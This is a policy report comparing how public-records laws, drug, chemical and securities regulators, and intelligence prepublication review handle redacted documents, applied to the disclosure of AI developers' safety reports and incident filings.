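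## Public-records requests for safety documents held by governments

Public-records laws let anyone ask a government office for documents it holds. If an American office refuses, the requester can sue, and a judge can read the withheld text and order its release, a power METR lacks over the reports it reviews. But neither California nor New York receives the unredacted copy of a safety framework, so a request to either state can't obtain it. Both states receive some safety documents that the public never sees, but their AI laws exempt most of those from requests.

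### What California and New York exempt

According to the legislative digest on the website of CalMatters, a non-profit news organization, SB 53 exempts three kinds of report from the California Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, reports on the risks of internal use, and reports that protected employees make under the whistleblower provisions. The exemption for incident reports probably covers those from the public, because the public and developers use the same reporting system.

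New York exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from its Freedom of Information Law. IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, notes that the exemption also covers any report that DIGIT, the state's new AI office, passes to another government body. A requester therefore can't get around the exemption by asking the attorney general for a copy.

| Document | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
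| Critical safety incident report | Exempt | Exempt |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Exempt | Exempt |
| Protected employee's report to the state | Exempt | The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions |
| Unredacted safety framework | The state does not receive it | Not on the Act's list of exemptions, but DIGIT does not yet require it |
| Developer's registration statement | None required | Open to request, subject to general exemptions |
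| Other letters and emails between the office and a developer | Open to request, subject to general exemptions | Open to request, subject to general exemptions |

The last row may be the most useful to a journalist. SB 53's list does not include emails in which a developer and California's emergency office argue over whether an event counted as an incident. The office could still withhold those emails under a general exemption, such as the one for trade secrets, but it would have to defend that decision if the requester sued.

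New York's general public-records rules would also matter if DIGIT began to require full frameworks. They protect trade secrets, other company information whose release would cause "substantial injury" to the company's competitive position, and records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. A training method would probably stay secret, but a finding that the developer had skipped one of its own tests might not, because releasing it would embarrass the developer without helping its rivals much.

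State exemptions may not protect a report once the state shares it with a federal agency. California can share incident reports with the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*. A federal agency would then answer requests for those reports under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 3 of FOIA incorporates secrecy rules only from other federal statutes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026), so the agency would need another ground for withholding a report, most likely Exemption 4.

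### Exemption 4 and the company's right to sue

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. It could apply to much of what developers give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the government about reports of the same order. Unless the policy changes, an outsider who wants an assessment has to request it.

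For 45 years, when companies were required to give the government information, courts generally treated it as confidential only if its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture in 2011 how much each store received in food-stamp payments. The department lost at trial and did not appeal, so a grocery trade association took over the defense. The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary. Three justices would also have required genuine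 harm to the owner's business.

Suppose CAISI holds a result showing that a model's safeguards fail in one in five conversations. Under the old test, an agency relying on competitive harm would have had to explain how rivals could use the result, and bad publicity did not count. Now CAISI may be able to withhold the result if the developer never publishes such results and CAISI promised to keep them private. An agency can therefore meet one of the conditions for withholding by promising confidentiality in its testing agreement.

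A 2016 amendment to FOIA limits this effect. Unless another law forbids disclosure, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that, under Exemption 4, the harm must be to the commercial or financial interests of the information's owner. The court still upheld the withholding in that case. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow its reading.

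Under a 1987 executive order, an agency must usually notify a company of a request for its documents and give it time to object before releasing them. If the agency rejects the objections, it must explain why in writing and set a release date, which gives the company time to sue. The Supreme Court allowed such suits, known as reverse-FOIA suits, in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979).

A requester who sues for a document has an easier legal case than a company that sues to stop its release. In the requester's suit, the judge considers the question afresh and the agency must justify its refusal, while in the company's suit, the judge usually asks only whether the agency decided reasonably on the information it had. But an agency that agrees with the company can refuse the request, and the requester then has to find a lawyer.

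### Waymo's permit documents

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, brought a state version of the reverse-FOIA suit in January 2022. It had applied to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for a permit, and someone whom the department did not publicly identify asked for the application and related correspondence. The department let Waymo choose the redactions and sent the requester the redacted copy. When the requester objected, the department told Waymo it would release the full text unless a court stopped it.

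The disputed passages described how Waymo's cars handle emergencies, what the company does if a car drives somewhere it shouldn't, and the cars' limits on freeways, in tunnels and on steep hills. Waymo said they contained trade secrets. On February 22, about a month after Waymo sued, a Sacramento court granted a preliminary injunction that kept the passages secret. Such an injunction lasts only until the court decides the case, but this was the last widely reported ruling.

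The department avoided judging the redactions itself, relying first on Waymo's choices and then on the court. But its staff had read the application to decide whether the cars were safe enough for public roads, so they were probably better placed than a judge to say which passages mattered to safety and which would mainly help a competitor.

### Tesla's crash narratives

Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA publishes most of each report, but a company can claim confidentiality for the system's version, the crash narrative, and whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for. Tesla claimed it for the narratives, and NHTSA replaced them with a note that they "may" contain confidential business information. The wording suggests that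 NHTSA had accepted Tesla's claims provisionally, without ruling on each one.

Readers could still count the crashes and see when and where they happened, but they often couldn't tell what the car had done. The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the missing information. Tesla opposed release in June 2025, arguing that competitors could use the data to compare how versions of its system performed. The case was still undecided then, four years after the reporting order took effect.

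Waymo let NHTSA publish its crash narratives, which suggests that a company can describe a crash without giving away its technology. That may not have helped the Post much, because under *Argus Leader* confidentiality depends on how the owner treats the information. A company that has always kept its crash narratives secret therefore has a stronger claim to confidentiality than one that has published a few, even if the narratives reveal equally little.

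### The suit over federal review of frontier models

The largest American test of these rules for AI so far concerns the government's own documents. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a powerful new model before release. The government would also help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The order also called for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE.

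The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but showed it only to selected companies. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that there were no plans to publish it. According to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, replied that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark for testing models, but not to hide how the program works.

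On August 7, the non-profit Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, the companies involved in each program, and the legal authority for each. It also asked the agencies to expedite their responses.

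Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court in Washington on September 1, describes how agencies responded to the group's FOIA requests. The cyber director's office said it lacked the resources to answer within FOIA's limit of 20 working days. Treasury and the export-control bureau did not reply within the required 10 days to the request for faster processing. The science office told the group to deliver its request another way. Protect Democracy argued that the records would lose their value within weeks because developers were releasing new models under rules that outsiders could not read. It sought all non-exempt records by September 30, along with an index giving the reason for each refusal.

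The group narrowed its request on September 15, as part of what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* calls an agreement with the government. It got the index but none of the records. On October 30, 84 days after the request, the cyber director's office wrote that all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, were exempt in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out what the index lists:

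- The seven-page framework, dated July 31. The government cites Exemption 1 (national security), Exemption 3 (here, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information) and Exemption 5 (internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice).
- A seven-page draft executive order dated May 24, which the government identifies as the record covering legal authority. It cites Exemption 5.
- 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government cites Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, because it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists.

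Some of these claims look open to challenge. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, and Protect Democracy says in its complaint that the White House had acknowledged the framework was not classified. The government may have classified it since, or the official who described it as unclassified may have been wrong. Exemption 5 protects communications within the government, so showing the framework to companies seems to weaken that claim. The exemption also generally does not protect the deliberations in a document once an agency has adopted it as final policy.

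The Exemption 4 claim is stronger. Companies commonly keep customer lists private, and *Argus Leader* requires little more than that. A court might still distinguish a company's customer list from the government's decision about which customers get early access. The index lists no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms, so Protect Democracy could also ask whether the agencies searched properly.

In the documents it reviewed for its November 6 article, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework voluntarily. The Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) letter argues that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules for advanced AI.

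Protect Democracy asked for the rules of the review, not its results, so it would not get any developer's safety report even if it won the case. A request for a company's test results would probably face a stronger Exemption 4 claim, and the company could sue to block their release.

### Candor and outside checks

Supporters of exemptions argue that companies tell the government more if rivals, reporters and opposing lawyers can't read what they submit. The incident rules make this plausible. In New York, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours, often before it knows the cause. The report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether internal use was involved. Anything else, such as a guess about which safeguard failed, is voluntary. A lawyer who expected the report to become public would probably delete the guess, although it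 might be what officials most need. According to the legislature's findings in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), reporting lets the government monitor, assess and respond to dangerous capabilities.

However, the exemptions in both states cover whole reports, including the facts a developer must provide anyway. A judge reviewing a refusal would mainly have to decide whether the document was an incident report or an internal-use report, not whether releasing a particular sentence would do harm. A developer whose incident report is exempt by statute does not have to persuade a court that specific passages deserve protection, as Waymo did.

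The exemption can also protect the office that receives the report. If officials read a warning and did nothing, and a similar accident followed, the public could not obtain the warning to find out what the officials had known. The yearly summaries are unlikely to reveal such a failure, because the same offices write them and combine the incidents. Starting in 2027, California's Attorney General will publish a similar summary of employees' reports, according to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service.

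A narrower exemption could keep much of the benefit. The state could release the date, the model and the type of harm, and withhold the developer's explanation unless a court ordered otherwise. NHTSA publishes the basic facts of crash reports in much the same way, and carmakers must still file them. But readers often need the withheld explanation, as Tesla's example shows.

A time limit on these exemptions would help with that. A developer's early guess about a failed safeguard is sensitive while the flaw remains, but much less so once the company has fixed it and retired the model. Neither state's exemption expires, so an incident report filed in 2027 could still be exempt from disclosure in 2047.

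## Regulators that check company redactions before publication

Some regulators routinely check companies' redactions, whereas a court rules on a withheld document only after an agency has refused a request and the requester has sued. Drug regulators in Europe and Canada check clinical trial reports this way, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on companies' claims that facts about their chemicals are confidential. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to approve redactions in the contracts that companies file with it, but since 2019 it has let companies redact without asking. Its experience before and after that change is the closest thing to a test of what prior review adds.

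### Clinical trial reports in Europe

A company that wants to sell a medicine throughout the EU sends its trial reports to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose experts use them to judge whether the drug works and is safe. The agency began publishing these reports in October 2016 under a rule called Policy 0070. It publishes them after it finishes assessing the drug. Companies may redact commercially confidential information and details that could identify patients. Information counts as commercially confidential only if it is not already public and publishing it could undermine the company's "legitimate economic interest".

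In the policy's first year, the agency contacted each company six months before its documents were due. The company sent back a copy with every proposed redaction marked, and a table justifying the commercial ones. Agency staff checked that the package was complete and ruled on each commercial redaction. The company then prepared a final version that followed the rulings, and the agency published it.

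EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the 54 applications published in that period. Companies proposed 454 commercial redactions (a passage repeated within a document counts once), and the agency rejected 345 (76%). Commercial redactions remained on 134 of 1.3 million pages.

Staff could give more than one reason for a rejection. They found the justification insufficient for 216 proposals and irrelevant for 50. They rejected 172 because the information was already public, 61 because the passage contained nothing innovative, and 57 on public interest grounds.

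The 345 rejections probably overstate how much information readers would have lost without the review. Redacting a fact that anyone can look up does little harm, and a company that gave a poor reason for a redaction may have had a better one. Companies may also request more redactions than they expect to get when they know that an official will reject some. The public-interest rejections are the best evidence of what the review adds, because a company deciding alone has little reason to reject its own redactions on those grounds.

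The agency accepted the other 109 proposals. Of these, 39 concerned a product's exact composition, 24 laboratory methods and 18 plans for future development. It also let companies hide parts of 11 contracts with suppliers, but this category does not cover terms about who was responsible for conducting the study. Under the same rule, an AI developer could conceal what it paid a testing firm but probably not which tests the firm carried out.

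Companies seem to have learned what the agency would accept. They proposed commercial redactions in 28 of the 54 applications in the first year but in only 7 of the 46 published in 2022, according to *Transparency* (Quigley, 2023), a presentation by the official who runs the program. The agency accepted redactions in 3 of those 7. All 46 concerned Covid-19 products, for which companies may have been under unusual pressure to be open, so the review may not fully explain the decline.

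Companies redacted much more text on patient privacy grounds. In 27 of the 54 applications, they redacted all of the case narratives, which describe what happened to individual patients. In 11, they removed every adverse reaction listed in the trial reports. A doctor judging a drug's safety might need those passages more than anything on the 134 pages.

The agency also examined privacy redactions but gave companies much more choice over them. In *EMA update on Clinical Data Publication (CDP)*, Henry-Eude (2018) complained that companies redacted whole narratives without explaining why and had not adequately considered whether readers could still reach the same conclusions from the redacted report, or "any conclusions at all".

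### Delay and suspension in Europe

Policy 0070 originally gave the agency 60 days from the European Commission's decision on a medicine to publish the trial reports. The agency said it lacked the resources to meet this limit. The cancer drug Kyprolis, for example, won approval in November 2015, and its trial reports appeared on October 20, 2016, about eleven months later.

By the end of 2017, 337 applications fell under the policy, and the agency had published the reports for 64. According to Henry-Eude's figures, another 19 were in progress and 34 would start shortly. That left 220 waiting, although not all had passed the 60-day limit.

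Much of the work was correcting companies' paperwork. Of the 54 packages published in the first year, 14 had failed the initial check and 19 had needed a further correction at the end, most often because the company had applied the privacy redactions wrongly or not at all. The agency offered individual help to companies going through the process for the first time. The 33 that accepted were twice as likely to pass the initial check as the six that declined.

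Then Brexit forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam, and it cut back work that it considered less essential. It suspended the program in December 2018, according to EMA (2023). It made an exception for Covid-19 products from 2020 but did not restart the program for other medicines until September 2023, almost five years after the suspension. The agency still had to assess new medicines, but it could more easily postpone publishing the evidence, even though no court had struck down the policy and the law had not changed.

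The restarted program began with medicines containing new active substances. The agency now aims to publish within 120 days of its expert committee's opinion on whether to approve a medicine. A company can send its proposed redactions before that opinion and must send them no later than 30 days after it. The agency's review may then take up to 84 days. The Commission's decision usually comes about two months after the opinion, so the new limit falls at roughly the same point as the old one. The agency has tried to make the new limit achievable by narrowing the scope, starting the paperwork earlier and standardizing the forms.

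The first packages were available in January 2024, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication*. This timing fits the 120-day limit for opinions given in September. The agency planned to extend the program in 2025 to all new medicines except generics and similar copies, and to major new uses of existing ones. This stage started in May 2025, according to *Navigating the New EMA Policy 0070 Step 2* by the software company Instem.

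The documents that had accumulated in the meantime may be published only on request. Quigley (2024), in *Clinical Data Publication (Policy 0070) relaunch*, proposed this because working through them in order would take too many staff. Readers would then have to request the documents for those medicines, which the policy was meant to make unnecessary.

### Health Canada's narrower exceptions

Canada has run a similar scheme since it amended its drug regulations in March 2019. Health Canada, the country's drug regulator, had earlier refused to give a researcher unpublished trial data unless he agreed to keep it confidential. A court ordered it to release the data without that condition, as Bereskin & Parr's *Health Canada Ordered to Release Clinical Trial Information to Researcher* recounts.

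European officials have to judge whether publishing a passage could harm the company, but the Canadian regulation mostly settles this in advance. Once Health Canada has made its final decision on a drug, clinical information generally stops being confidential business information. The two exceptions are information about uses for which the company did not seek approval, which could give rivals clues about the company's plans, and descriptions of tests or methods that only the manufacturer uses. The company must justify each redaction under one of these exceptions, and Health Canada accepts or rejects the justification.

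Health Canada aims to publish a package within 120 days of starting the process, according to Certara, a firm that helps drug companies prepare such documents. Torys' *Public access to clinical information on drugs and medical devices granted* (2019) warned manufacturers that if they missed the deadlines for their redacted reports, Health Canada might release the information without their input. Delay therefore puts a company's secrets at risk, whereas under most arrangements it protects them.

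Health Canada had posted only 166 records by November 14, 2025, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL, which is about 25 a year since the portal opened. The Canadian scheme kept running while the European one was suspended. The two agencies now share a template in which companies explain how they protected patients' identities, which should save work for companies that must publish the same trial in both places.

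### Confidential chemicals in the United States

American chemical makers send the EPA information about their products under the Toxic Substances Control Act. They often ask the agency to keep a chemical's exact identity secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to look up research on it. Congress amended the Act in June 2016 to make the EPA check many of these requests instead of accepting them without review.

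A company must justify its claim when it submits the information. Among other things, it needs a reasonable basis for concluding that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position and that rivals could not readily discover the information by analyzing the product. The EPA has 90 days to review every claim about the identity of a chemical already on the market. For most other claims, it must review a representative sample of at least 25%. The agency's General Counsel, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision.

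If the EPA rejects a claim, it gives its reasons in writing and notifies the company at least 30 days before it intends to disclose anything. The company can appeal to a federal district court. If no appeal succeeds, the chemical's name moves to the public part of a national inventory, which the EPA updates about every six months. Until then, readers can see only the rest of the submission.

By April 1, 2025, the EPA had made final decisions in 10,693 cases. It had rejected all the reviewed claims in 3,042 of them and some of the claims in another 1,168, or 39% of decided cases in total, according to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. The European figure of 76% is not directly comparable because it counts individual redactions, while one EPA case can contain several claims. Companies withdrew every claim in another 573 cases, perhaps in some of them because they could not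 justify the claims.

The EPA has not kept to the 90-day limit. In April 2025 it appears to have had 7,520 cases still under review, since it had received 25,027 and finished 17,507. The agency's own table lists 17,364 under review, which looks like a mistake. Six months earlier, the EPA had reported 7,121 pending cases. Fewer than 2,000 new cases arrived between the two reports, so at least 5,500 of those pending in April must have been more than six months old. Some belong to a separate review of older chemicals, for which the law allows more time, so the exact number of overdue cases can't be calculated from these figures.

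That separate review is also late, and the EPA has extended its deadline, most recently to February 2026. APA Engineering's *EPA’s Ongoing Review of CBI Claims* attributes the extension partly to a shortage of money in 2024 and 2025, which left the agency unable to keep enough staff or pay contractors to fix its computer systems. Because of faults in those systems, the agency sent only 254 of 520 final decisions in 2024.

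Auditors have looked mainly at another of the EPA's duties under the same Act, assessing new chemicals for danger. The GAO found in 2023 that the EPA typically finished those assessments within the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time from 2017 to 2022. The agency told the GAO that the main reason was a lack of staff. The EPA's inspector general also blamed staffing in August 2023, and recommended that the agency find out why the systems holding confidential information broke down so often, according to Mondaq. These audits did not measure the confidentiality reviews, but both programs operate under the same law and share a budget and some of the faulty software.

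Congress also limited most confidentiality claims made since June 2016 to ten years. A company can renew a claim by justifying it, and otherwise the claim expires without the EPA having to rule on it. The first claims began to expire in June 2026, and Boucher (2026) writes that the EPA expects several thousand submissions to reach the ten-year limit by the end of 2027. The EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before a claim expires and must review a renewal request within 30 days.

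### The SEC before and after 2019

A listed company must file its important contracts with the SEC, where investors can read them. These contracts often contain prices or technical terms that would help a competitor. Until 2019, a company that wanted to redact such terms sent the SEC a formal request along with the unredacted contract. The SEC issued an order granting or denying the request. If it refused, the company had to refile the contract without the redactions, according to the law firm Troutman.

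The company had to show that the redacted terms were immaterial, meaning unimportant to a reasonable investor, and that publishing them would cause it competitive harm. The SEC's rule therefore requires a company to publish any material term, however useful to a rival, whereas the American AI laws have no such requirement.

Since April 2, 2019, companies have been able to redact material contracts without first asking the SEC. The test for redactions stayed the same at first (Arnold & Porter, 2019), but companies now applied it themselves and marked the redactions in the filed copy. SEC staff can still choose a filing to examine, ask for the full contract and require the company to restore passages that don't qualify. After the *Argus Leader* ruling, the SEC also dropped the requirement to show competitive harm. According to Troutman's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential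 Treatment of Material Contracts*, a redacted term must now be immaterial and of a type that the company customarily and actually keeps private.

*Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (2022) examines what happened next by looking for signs that redacted terms mattered to the market. The researchers note that the SEC's two original conditions can conflict, because a term that would help a competitor will often interest an investor too. They measured how quickly a company's share price reflected new information after the company filed a contract. They also measured insider trading, which in this kind of research usually means any trading by a company's executives and directors, much of it legal.

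Share prices adjusted significantly more slowly, and insiders traded significantly more, after companies filed redacted contracts than after they filed complete ones. After the SEC stopped approving redactions in advance, companies redacted more often and the difference in insider trading grew, but the speed of price adjustment did not change. The researchers concluded that at least some redacted information was material to investors and that weaker oversight might not serve investors well.

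Redactions could have increased without abuse. Writing a formal request costs money, and before 2019 some companies may have published a harmless but sensitive price because hiding it wasn't worth the legal fees. Without that cost, they would redact more even if every redaction met the test. The growth in insider trading is harder to explain this way, since executives have little to gain from knowing an immaterial term.

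However, prices did not adjust more slowly than before, which they should have done if companies had started hiding a great deal that investors needed. Comparing the years before and after a rule change also picks up anything else that changed at the same time, such as the pandemic in a study that runs past 2020, or the looser test in one that runs longer still. The evidence suggests that prior approval prevented some redactions that mattered, but probably not many. It also suggests that the SEC approved some material redactions when it was still reading every request, if the pattern for redacted contracts in general holds for the earlier years.

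### Errors caught and time lost

The table compares what a company has to show in each system and how long readers may wait.

| System | When a company may redact | Time allowed for the check | What the public can read meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA, Policy 0070 | The information is not public, and publishing it could undermine the company's economic interests | 120 days from the committee's opinion, including at most 84 days of review | The agency's own assessment of the medicine |
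| Health Canada | The information falls into one of two categories | 120 days from the start of the process, as a target | Not the trial reports |
| EPA | Disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, among other conditions | 90 days | The submission without the claimed information |
| SEC until 2019 | The term is immaterial, and publishing it would cause competitive harm | No fixed limit | The redacted contract |
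| SEC now | The term is immaterial, and the company keeps such terms private | No check unless the staff ask for one | The redacted contract |

The European and American reviewers caught many claims that companies could not support. Some were careless, such as the 172 proposals to hide facts that were already public, which a company's own staff could have caught. An outside reviewer is more useful for rejecting claims that suit the company or asking for missing reasons. More than half of the European rejections involved an insufficient justification. An AI developer that writes "public safety considerations" on a removed appendix gives less explanation than a drug company must give for one redacted laboratory method.

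None of these checks delays a product. The European committee gives its opinion on a medicine before the agency finishes reviewing the redactions, and a chemical can be on sale for years while the EPA considers whether to reveal its name. This suggests that a regulator could check an AI developer's redactions without delaying the release of a model. But readers would have to wait for the regulator's ruling. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, so a regulator that took 120 days over each one might not rule until after the next report.

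Regulators differ in what they let the public read during the review. The SEC let investors read the redacted contract at once and considered the redactions afterwards. The European agency holds back the trial reports until the review is finished, so a dispute over one paragraph can keep 20,000 undisputed pages from the public. The SEC's order suits AI documents better. A developer could publish its redacted report on the day it releases a model, as California already requires for transparency reports, and restore any passage that the regulator later decides it should not have removed.

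Regulators also need the full text, and drug agencies have a large advantage because their experts have already read the trial reports to assess the medicine, so they know which passages support the conclusion. The EU's AI Office is in a similar position because it receives the full model reports, but it has no duty to check the published summaries against them. California and New York have no comparable assessment for a review to draw on. Their rules resemble the SEC's present system, in which companies redact first, except that the SEC can demand the full text at any time.

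A regulator short of staff could copy the EPA and review every claim of the most important kind but only a sample of the others. Sampling is better at deterring improper redactions than at finding a particular one. If each of a developer's reports had a one in four chance of being read, and the regulator always recognized an improper redaction, a developer that made one in every report would have about a 32% chance of getting through four reports unnoticed. The METR reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports found only a handful of redactions in each, so a regulator might not need to sample at all. It would have more trouble finding people qualified to judge the redactions than finding time to read them.

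### When the text itself is dangerous

The commercial redactions in these systems protect companies from their competitors. If the EPA wrongly reveals a chemical's name, the manufacturer loses money. A developer that removes a training method from a risk report is protecting itself in a similar way, so rules from the older systems could carry over without much change. For instance, a legislature could follow Canada and declare that safety test results stop being confidential once a model is on sale, with a few narrow exceptions.

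A passage about making a pathogen is different because anyone could misuse it and publication can't be undone. Canada's practice of publishing when a company misses its deadline would be reckless for such passages. The SEC's rule that a company must publish every material term would also fail, since a passage can be both material and dangerous. These passages would need a rule that keeps them secret until a qualified reviewer clears them, along with the kind of third-party statement that STREAM recommends.

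Patient privacy is the closest parallel in the older systems to AI safety redactions, because a reader can do harm just by learning who a patient is. Under the European guidance, companies that calculate the risk of a patient being identified should keep it at or below 0.09, or about 1 in 11. Companies calculated this risk in only 4 of the first 54 applications. In 34 others, they assessed it qualitatively, which usually led them to black out the details.

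The European agency therefore cut commercial redactions to almost nothing, while companies removed whole case narratives for privacy. Some of those removals were surely right, particularly for rare diseases, where a few details can identify a patient. But when a regulator is strict about one ground for redaction and lenient about another, companies have an obvious reason to use the lenient one for doubtful redactions. An AI developer whose trade-secret claims kept failing could claim instead that publishing the same passage would threaten public safety, and an official afraid of releasing information that could help someone build a weapon would be inclined to agree.

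A reviewer can resist this without publishing anything dangerous by asking how much of the passage needs to be removed. In the invented paragraph discussed earlier, public safety justified removing one laboratory step but not the test scores around it. The European agency similarly tells companies that redact for commercial reasons to avoid blacking out entire paragraphs or pages. It also asks them to consider whether other researchers can still use the report after privacy redactions.

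Redactions can also fail because of technical mistakes. In 2017, a drug company sent the European agency a file with readable text beneath a redaction. The agency published it, a member of the public reported the problem the next day, and the documents came down within 48 hours of publication. A later assessment found a negligible risk that anyone could identify a patient from the file. If the exposed text were instructions for a weapon, 48 hours would be far too long, and each extra office that holds an unredacted copy is another place from which it could leak. To limit that risk, a reviewer could read such passages on the developer's premises and keep no copy.

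For information that has to stay secret, the EPA also uses a method that takes less work. When it approves a company's claim that a chemical's identity is confidential, it assigns the chemical a unique identifier, so readers can tell which public documents concern the same substance without learning its name. AI developers could label a redacted incident or an unreleased model in the same way. Anthropic removed an incident in full from the August 2026 risk report, so readers can't tell whether later documents discuss it. With a permanent label, they could at least follow whether the company had investigated the incident, changed a safeguard or seen it happen again.

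## Security review of manuscripts before publication

American intelligence and defense agencies check what their current and former staff want to publish, whereas drug and chemical regulators check what a company wants to hide. An author sends the agency a manuscript and must wait to publish until the agency has marked the passages that must come out. A security reviewer can only remove text, unlike a drug regulator, which can make a company restore it.

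### The contract

The duty to submit manuscripts rests largely on agreements that staff sign. Frank Snepp signed one when he joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1968, promising not to publish anything about the agency or intelligence generally, during or after his employment, without the agency's approval. He later published a book about the CIA's activities in South Vietnam without showing it to the agency first. The government sued him, but conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

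In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), six Supreme Court justices held that Snepp had violated the trust placed in him by publishing his book without the required review, regardless of what it contained, and they gave the government his profits from it. Three justices dissented, arguing that no statute or contract authorized this penalty and that Snepp had not revealed anything the contract was meant to protect.

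The majority also said that if Snepp had submitted the book and then refused to cut a passage, the CIA would have had to ask a judge to block publication. In practice, few disputes reach a judge. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, argues in *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review* that agencies effectively have the last word, because lawsuits are slow and expensive and courts almost always defer to the agency.

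### What reviewers may remove

The rules differ between agencies. Niemeyer (2021), in *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines*, a federal appeals court ruling, describes four sets of them.

| Agency | What the reviewer looks for | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Classified information only | 30 days as a general rule; longer for long or complex texts |
| Department of Defense | Classified, export-controlled or other protected information, including harmless-looking details that could together reveal a secret | Authors should submit articles at least 10 working days before publication and books at least 30 |
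| National Security Agency | Anything that is not both unclassified and approved for release | 25 days |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Sensitive intelligence information | 30 days, "as priorities and resources allow" |

These targets are not binding. An author can appeal a decision only within the same agency, and the Knight Institute found that the Defense Department and the intelligence director's office set no time limit for answering appeals.

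A reviewer may also send the manuscript to any other agency with an interest in it, and the strictest agency can then decide the outcome. The Army cleared a memoir by Anthony Shaffer, a former reserve officer, with modest changes. Months later the Defense Intelligence Agency saw a copy and showed it to other agencies, which led to about 250 redactions, one of which removed the fact that "sig int" means signals intelligence.

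### How long the reviews take

Much of what outsiders know about delays comes from Freedom of Information Act lawsuits by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight Institute, which produced thousands of pages of government records, according to the Knight Institute. The two groups used some of the records in 2019 when they challenged the whole review system on behalf of five former officials. Their complaint, *Edgar et al v. Coats et al* (Justia, 2019), quotes a draft report by the CIA's inspector general.

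The CIA received 43 submissions in 1977 and more than 8,400 in 2015, of which about 3,400 were manuscripts. It reviewed about 1,000 pages a year in the mid-1970s and 150,000 in 2014. In 1983, the chairman of its review board testified that the average review took 13 days and that the board met its 30-day limit in nearly every case. In the draft report, the inspector general's office wrote that reviews of book-length manuscripts were "currently projected to take over a year" because the books were complex and many were already waiting.

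That figure is a projection for books, so it can't be compared directly with the 13-day average for submissions of every length. The plaintiffs' waits varied. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, usually waited less than two months for review of a book, but eleven months for his latest. Timothy Edgar, who had worked for the intelligence director, waited three months. Richard Immerman, a historian who had worked in the same office, waited about six, and Mark Fallon, a former Navy investigator, about seven. Reviews of short texts can also be slow. A former intelligence officer's appeal to the Defense Department about a single sentence took more than seven months.

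Powerful authors seem to wait less. The government took seven weeks to review Hillary Clinton's memoir and eight weeks to review former FBI director James Comey's, according to The Intercept's *Widespread Censorship of Former Government Employees Violates the First Amendment, Lawsuit Says* (2019). Emails showed that senior officials had pressed reviewers to finish these books quickly. The comparison with the CIA's projection is loose, because the books were different and the agencies may have been too, but it suggests that ordinary authors spend much of the year in a queue.

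### The challenge in *Edgar v. Haines*

The five plaintiffs argued that the rules were too vague, covered too many people, gave reviewers too much discretion and set no firm deadlines. A district court dismissed the case in April 2020, and the appeals court agreed in June 2021. The Supreme Court declined to hear it on May 23, 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines* page.

Judge Paul Niemeyer, writing for the appeals court, compared the process to a funnel. Authors must submit a great deal of writing, because a secret could be anywhere in it, but reviewers may remove only a narrow class of information. He also defended removing facts that newspapers have already printed, which annoys many authors. His reason was that a foreign government may doubt a press report but treat the same claim from a former official as authoritative confirmation.

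In 1980, the Supreme Court gave two further reasons for reviewing manuscripts before publication. First, an agency knows more than any one employee about what might expose a source, so it can spot a dangerous detail that the author thinks is harmless. Second, foreign informants need to believe that the CIA can keep a secret. The CIA's director testified in Snepp's case that some sources had stopped working with the agency and that allied services had questioned whether to keep sharing information.

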